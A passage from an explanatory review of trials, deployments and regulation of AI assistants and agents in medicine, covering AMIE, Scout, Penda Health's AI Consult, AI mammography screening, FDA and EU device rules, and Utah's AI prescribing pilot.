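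The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they added to or corrected a few. In one, AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. The preprint lists three such additions or corrections, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives up to six in its account of the published study. By the rule of three used earlier for MIRA, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The supervisors also spoke to each patient afterwards to clear up mistakes, so the result applies only to AMIE with a physician watching.

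Two of the patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, internists reviewed the records eight weeks later to establish a final diagnosis. It was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 cases, among the first three in 73 and first in 55 (56%). But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of doctors who may have read AMIE's list. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those cases, perhaps because they were easier or because the list had influenced the doctors.

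Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinic's, but found the clinic's management plans more practical and cost-effective. This comparison is imperfect too, because the clinic's doctors could examine the patient and usually had AMIE's transcript.

The patients were also not typical of the clinic. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in that period, and only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and it required a computer rather than a phone. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients.

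*The Lancet* published the study in October. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), has a more optimistic title than the design supports, because the study had no comparison group. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, which is encouraging but does not show that the visits went better. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial with the American provider Included Health that will compare Google's AI with standard practice in online care. The trial had produced no published results by early December.

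### Randomised trials of agents

Scout, a record-search system at Duke University's hospitals, is probably the clearest example of a tool-using agent in a completed randomised trial. It answers questions about a patient by searching notes, laboratory results and medications in several steps, and links each claim to its source. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 participants from seven specialties a total of 200 structured cases to complete with either Scout or the ordinary record system alone. Scout reduced the time taken by 37.6%, and the answers were not meaningfully less accurate or complete.

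The trial used set tasks, so it measured work saved rather than patients' health. In a pilot run at the same time, more than 200 staff used Scout over 6,600 times in three months. An automated judge checked Scout's answers for errors, but when people reviewed a sample of the claims it had flagged, they found that the patient's chart supported most of those claims. A hospital that monitors an agent with another language model may therefore get many false alarms. A later study of Scout in routine use, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), did not assess patient outcomes either.

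A trial in two San Diego emergency departments came closer to patient care. A language model checked records against SEP-1, an American quality measure for severe sepsis that takes 63 steps to review manually. Physicians in one group then received feedback on how well they had met the measure. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports that care met the measure for 82.9% of 180 patients in the feedback group and 70.1% of 121 in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths within 30 days or admissions to intensive care.

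Better documentation could explain much of the gain. The largest difference was in one component, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which was recorded as incomplete for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the control group. Boussina and colleagues note that this component is sensitive to documentation. Physicians may have given more fluid, or they may have learned to record why a patient should have less. The physicians also knew which group they were in, and one reviewer for McMaster University's KT+ service suggested that this could have influenced which patients they treated.

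It is also unclear whether this system is an agent. Clinical Trials Arena quotes the vendor's medical chief calling it "agentic AI", but a system can check a chart against a fixed list without choosing tools. Three of the study's authors co-founded the company and hold shares in it, according to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026).

Other trials tested chatbots that talk to patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised patients in China to test a chatbot that interviews them before they see a specialist. They measured how the visits ran and how people experienced them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two of Google's structured agents with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. This design can show whether the structure helps patients prepare,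 but not whether any of the three is better than none.

Trials that follow patients' health do not always find a benefit. Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports on a trial of a maternal health chatbot with 400 participants. After 12 months, the chatbot had made no difference to anxiety, depression, emergency visits or attendance at check-ups.

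Two registered trials may add to this evidence. In one, 180 Chinese physicians work through six simulated hospital admissions with an agent, with an ordinary language model, or without AI (Tundra Space's *Effects of Agent-assisted, LLM-assisted and Traditional Workflows on Diagnosis and Management Planning*). The agent reads the whole record, while physicians using the language model have to paste in text or screenshots. The trial could therefore show what an agent adds to a chatbot, which few studies have tested, though again without real patients. It is due to finish in December 2026. The other trial is meant to enrol 1,000 intensive care patients and count medical errors, but is listed as not yet recruiting (MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*). It tests decision support from a language model that may not be an agent.

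### An assistant in Kenya that only advises

The strongest evidence on patient outcomes comes from AI Consult, an assistant that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed and studied with OpenAI. It runs on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. It cannot order or prescribe anything, so it is an adviser rather than an agent.

In an earlier study, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex. These figures measure the quality of decisions, not patient outcomes.

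Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the assistant.

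| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The notes clearly improved, but the trial did not establish a benefit to patients. The raw rate of treatment failure was higher in the assisted group (2.2%) than in the control group (2.0%). The odds ratio adjusts for the clinic and the clinical officer, which matters because the groups were very uneven across clinics. At one clinic, for instance, assisted officers saw 1,088 of the patients analysed and unassisted officers saw 401. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw rates would hide a benefit.

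Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's decision about the advice justified in just 28.4%. A more accurate model would therefore solve only part of the problem.

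The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose an event happens to a share p₁ of patients without the assistant and p₂ with it. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Detecting a fall in deaths and admissions from 0.4% to 0.3% takes about 54,700 per group. A real trial would need more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also found a trial would need more than 100,000 patients in total for such rare events.

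They report no serious harm linked to the assistant and call it safe in their abstract, but say in the discussion that the trial could not establish equal safety. Researchers often face this choice of endpoint. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that some measures are easier to attribute to the language model, while others, such as deaths, matter more but depend on many other things.

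### The mammography trial

Researchers have tested one kind of medical AI in a trial as large as this arithmetic shows is needed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

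Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. The trial's interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, helps show whether a program is finding cancers that would have caused harm. If the extra cancers it found at screening were all harmless, the number of interval cancers would not fall. The trial therefore gives good evidence that radiologists can use the program to save work without missing a larger number of dangerous cancers, although it does not show that fewer women die.

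The mammography program is far easier to test than an agent because it does one job, on one kind of image, at a fixed point in the screening process. An agent such as MIRA has tens of thousands of possible actions, and a trial large enough to test it on common conditions might include very few patients who need any particular action.

### Hospital announcements and measured results

Hospitals often report how widely they use an agent before anyone has measured its effect on patients. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes Med-Go, a language model from Shanghai's East Hospital. Med-Go retrieves patients' histories and makes suggestions during consultations, but the doctor decides when the two disagree. According to the hospital team and local government, 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals use it. East Hospital is also developing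 more than 40 agents for specific tasks.

West China Hospital in Chengdu credits its medical documentation agent with writing more than 1.1 million records in 2025 and saving doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record. That saving is plausible for a long admission note. However, these figures don't measure patients' health, and the report does not explain how the hospital measured the time saved, whether it accounted for time doctors spent on corrections, or how often the records were wrong.

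A university hospital in Japan also has agents in operation on its own computers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates them on public benchmarks, hospital documents and invented data. The evaluation ran each of five demonstration scenarios once and used no patient data. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but it shows that a hospital can put an agent into service on evidence from the lowest stages.

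Reviews from 2026 draw cautious conclusions from this evidence. Ahn finds support for agents with limited functions, such as choosing among validated calculators under human oversight, but not for autonomous clinical action. Ardic (2026) finds mostly technical tests, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks. Baydili and colleagues say that, before hospitals adopt it, diagnostic AI in general needs independent tests in other places, prospective studies of consecutive patients, subgroup checks, and studies of how clinicians work with the system and how it affects patients. They say it also needs monitoring after its introduction. No agent described here has all of these. AMIE's clinic study, for example, was prospective, but its patients were volunteers at a single clinic.

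### Device rules for a system of many parts

Regulators in the United States and the European Union judge software mainly by its intended use, so they have no separate category for agents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it meets four conditions:

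- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software.

An assistant like Penda's might qualify for the exemption. An agent that outlines tumours on scans fails the first condition, and one that advises patients directly fails the third. An agent that places orders itself does more than recommend. The last condition is also hard for agents to meet, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that determined its answer. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed parts of its guidance on the exemption, for example for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

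An agent that uses authorised tools is not automatically authorised itself. Under its guidance on products with several functions, the FDA may consider how the unregulated functions affect the safety of the regulated ones. The maker of an agent that calls an approved nodule detector would therefore have to consider whether the language model sends the detector the right scan and reports its result correctly.

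A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such plans work well for retraining a detector on more images, but less well for an agent whose underlying model is replaced by an outside company, because the manufacturer may not know in advance what will change.

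In the AMIE clinic study, the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because the system had become too slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected only a minimal loss of performance. This was a sensible fix in a small research study with live supervision, but a company selling the system as a device would need evidence that the new version was as safe as the old one.

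In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent body must assess these devices before their makers can sell them. EU guidance lets a manufacturer divide software into modules and apply the device rules only to those with a medical purpose, but the combination must still be safe. An agent's orchestrator would be hard to treat as a non-medical module, since it selects which findings reach the doctor.

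The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and requires them to keep logs and allow human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, much as the American plans do. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the Act less strictly to medical devices.

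### Utah's prescribing pilots

American states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs, which gives AI companies another route to patients. Utah began a pilot on October 5, 2026 that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The state already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how oversight of Nolla's AI loosens:

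| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It is not known to be a tool-using agent, and choosing from such a list would not require one. The pilot is relevant to agents because another state or a hospital could copy its staged design for a system that does more.

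The thresholds of 100 and 500 suit a low-risk treatment. If reviewers find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be up to about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be far too high for an agent that prescribes blood thinners. The staged design also relies on the system staying the same. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the new version would be checked only through the weekly sample unless the state restarted the count.

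### The dispute over pace

Some people in the field think adoption is too slow. OpenAI describes a gap between what models can do and how clinics use them, which it tried to close in its work with Penda. The argument is strongest where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in OECD countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. Without AI assistance, many patients there would still see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child, who she thinks would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

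The case for waiting is that such stories leave out the patients whom an alert misled or distracted. Devex published a commentary on whether people are being honest about how far AI in African clinics still has to go. The results from Penda support that caution, since an assistant that reduced errors in one large study did not clearly reduce treatment failure in the next. If clinics everywhere had adopted it after the first study, there would have been no control group to reveal this. Harms would be even harder to notice, because sick patients often get worse anyway and a slightly higher rate would not stand out.

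Topol would like to see trials that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, but he doubts they will happen soon because they would be hard to fund and the models keep improving. Agweyu and colleagues' trial enrolled its patients in only 12 weeks by randomising clinicians who already used the same electronic record, which suggests that a good trial need not delay care for years. But its results appeared about a year later, when GPT-4o was already an old model.

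Early use and careful measurement can therefore be combined, at least for tools that advise. A hospital that cannot introduce an agent everywhere at once could choose at random which clinicians get it first and compare their patients with those of other clinicians. An agent that places orders itself poses a higher risk to the first patients, and the drawbacks of first testing it silently, without carrying out its orders, would be small by comparison.
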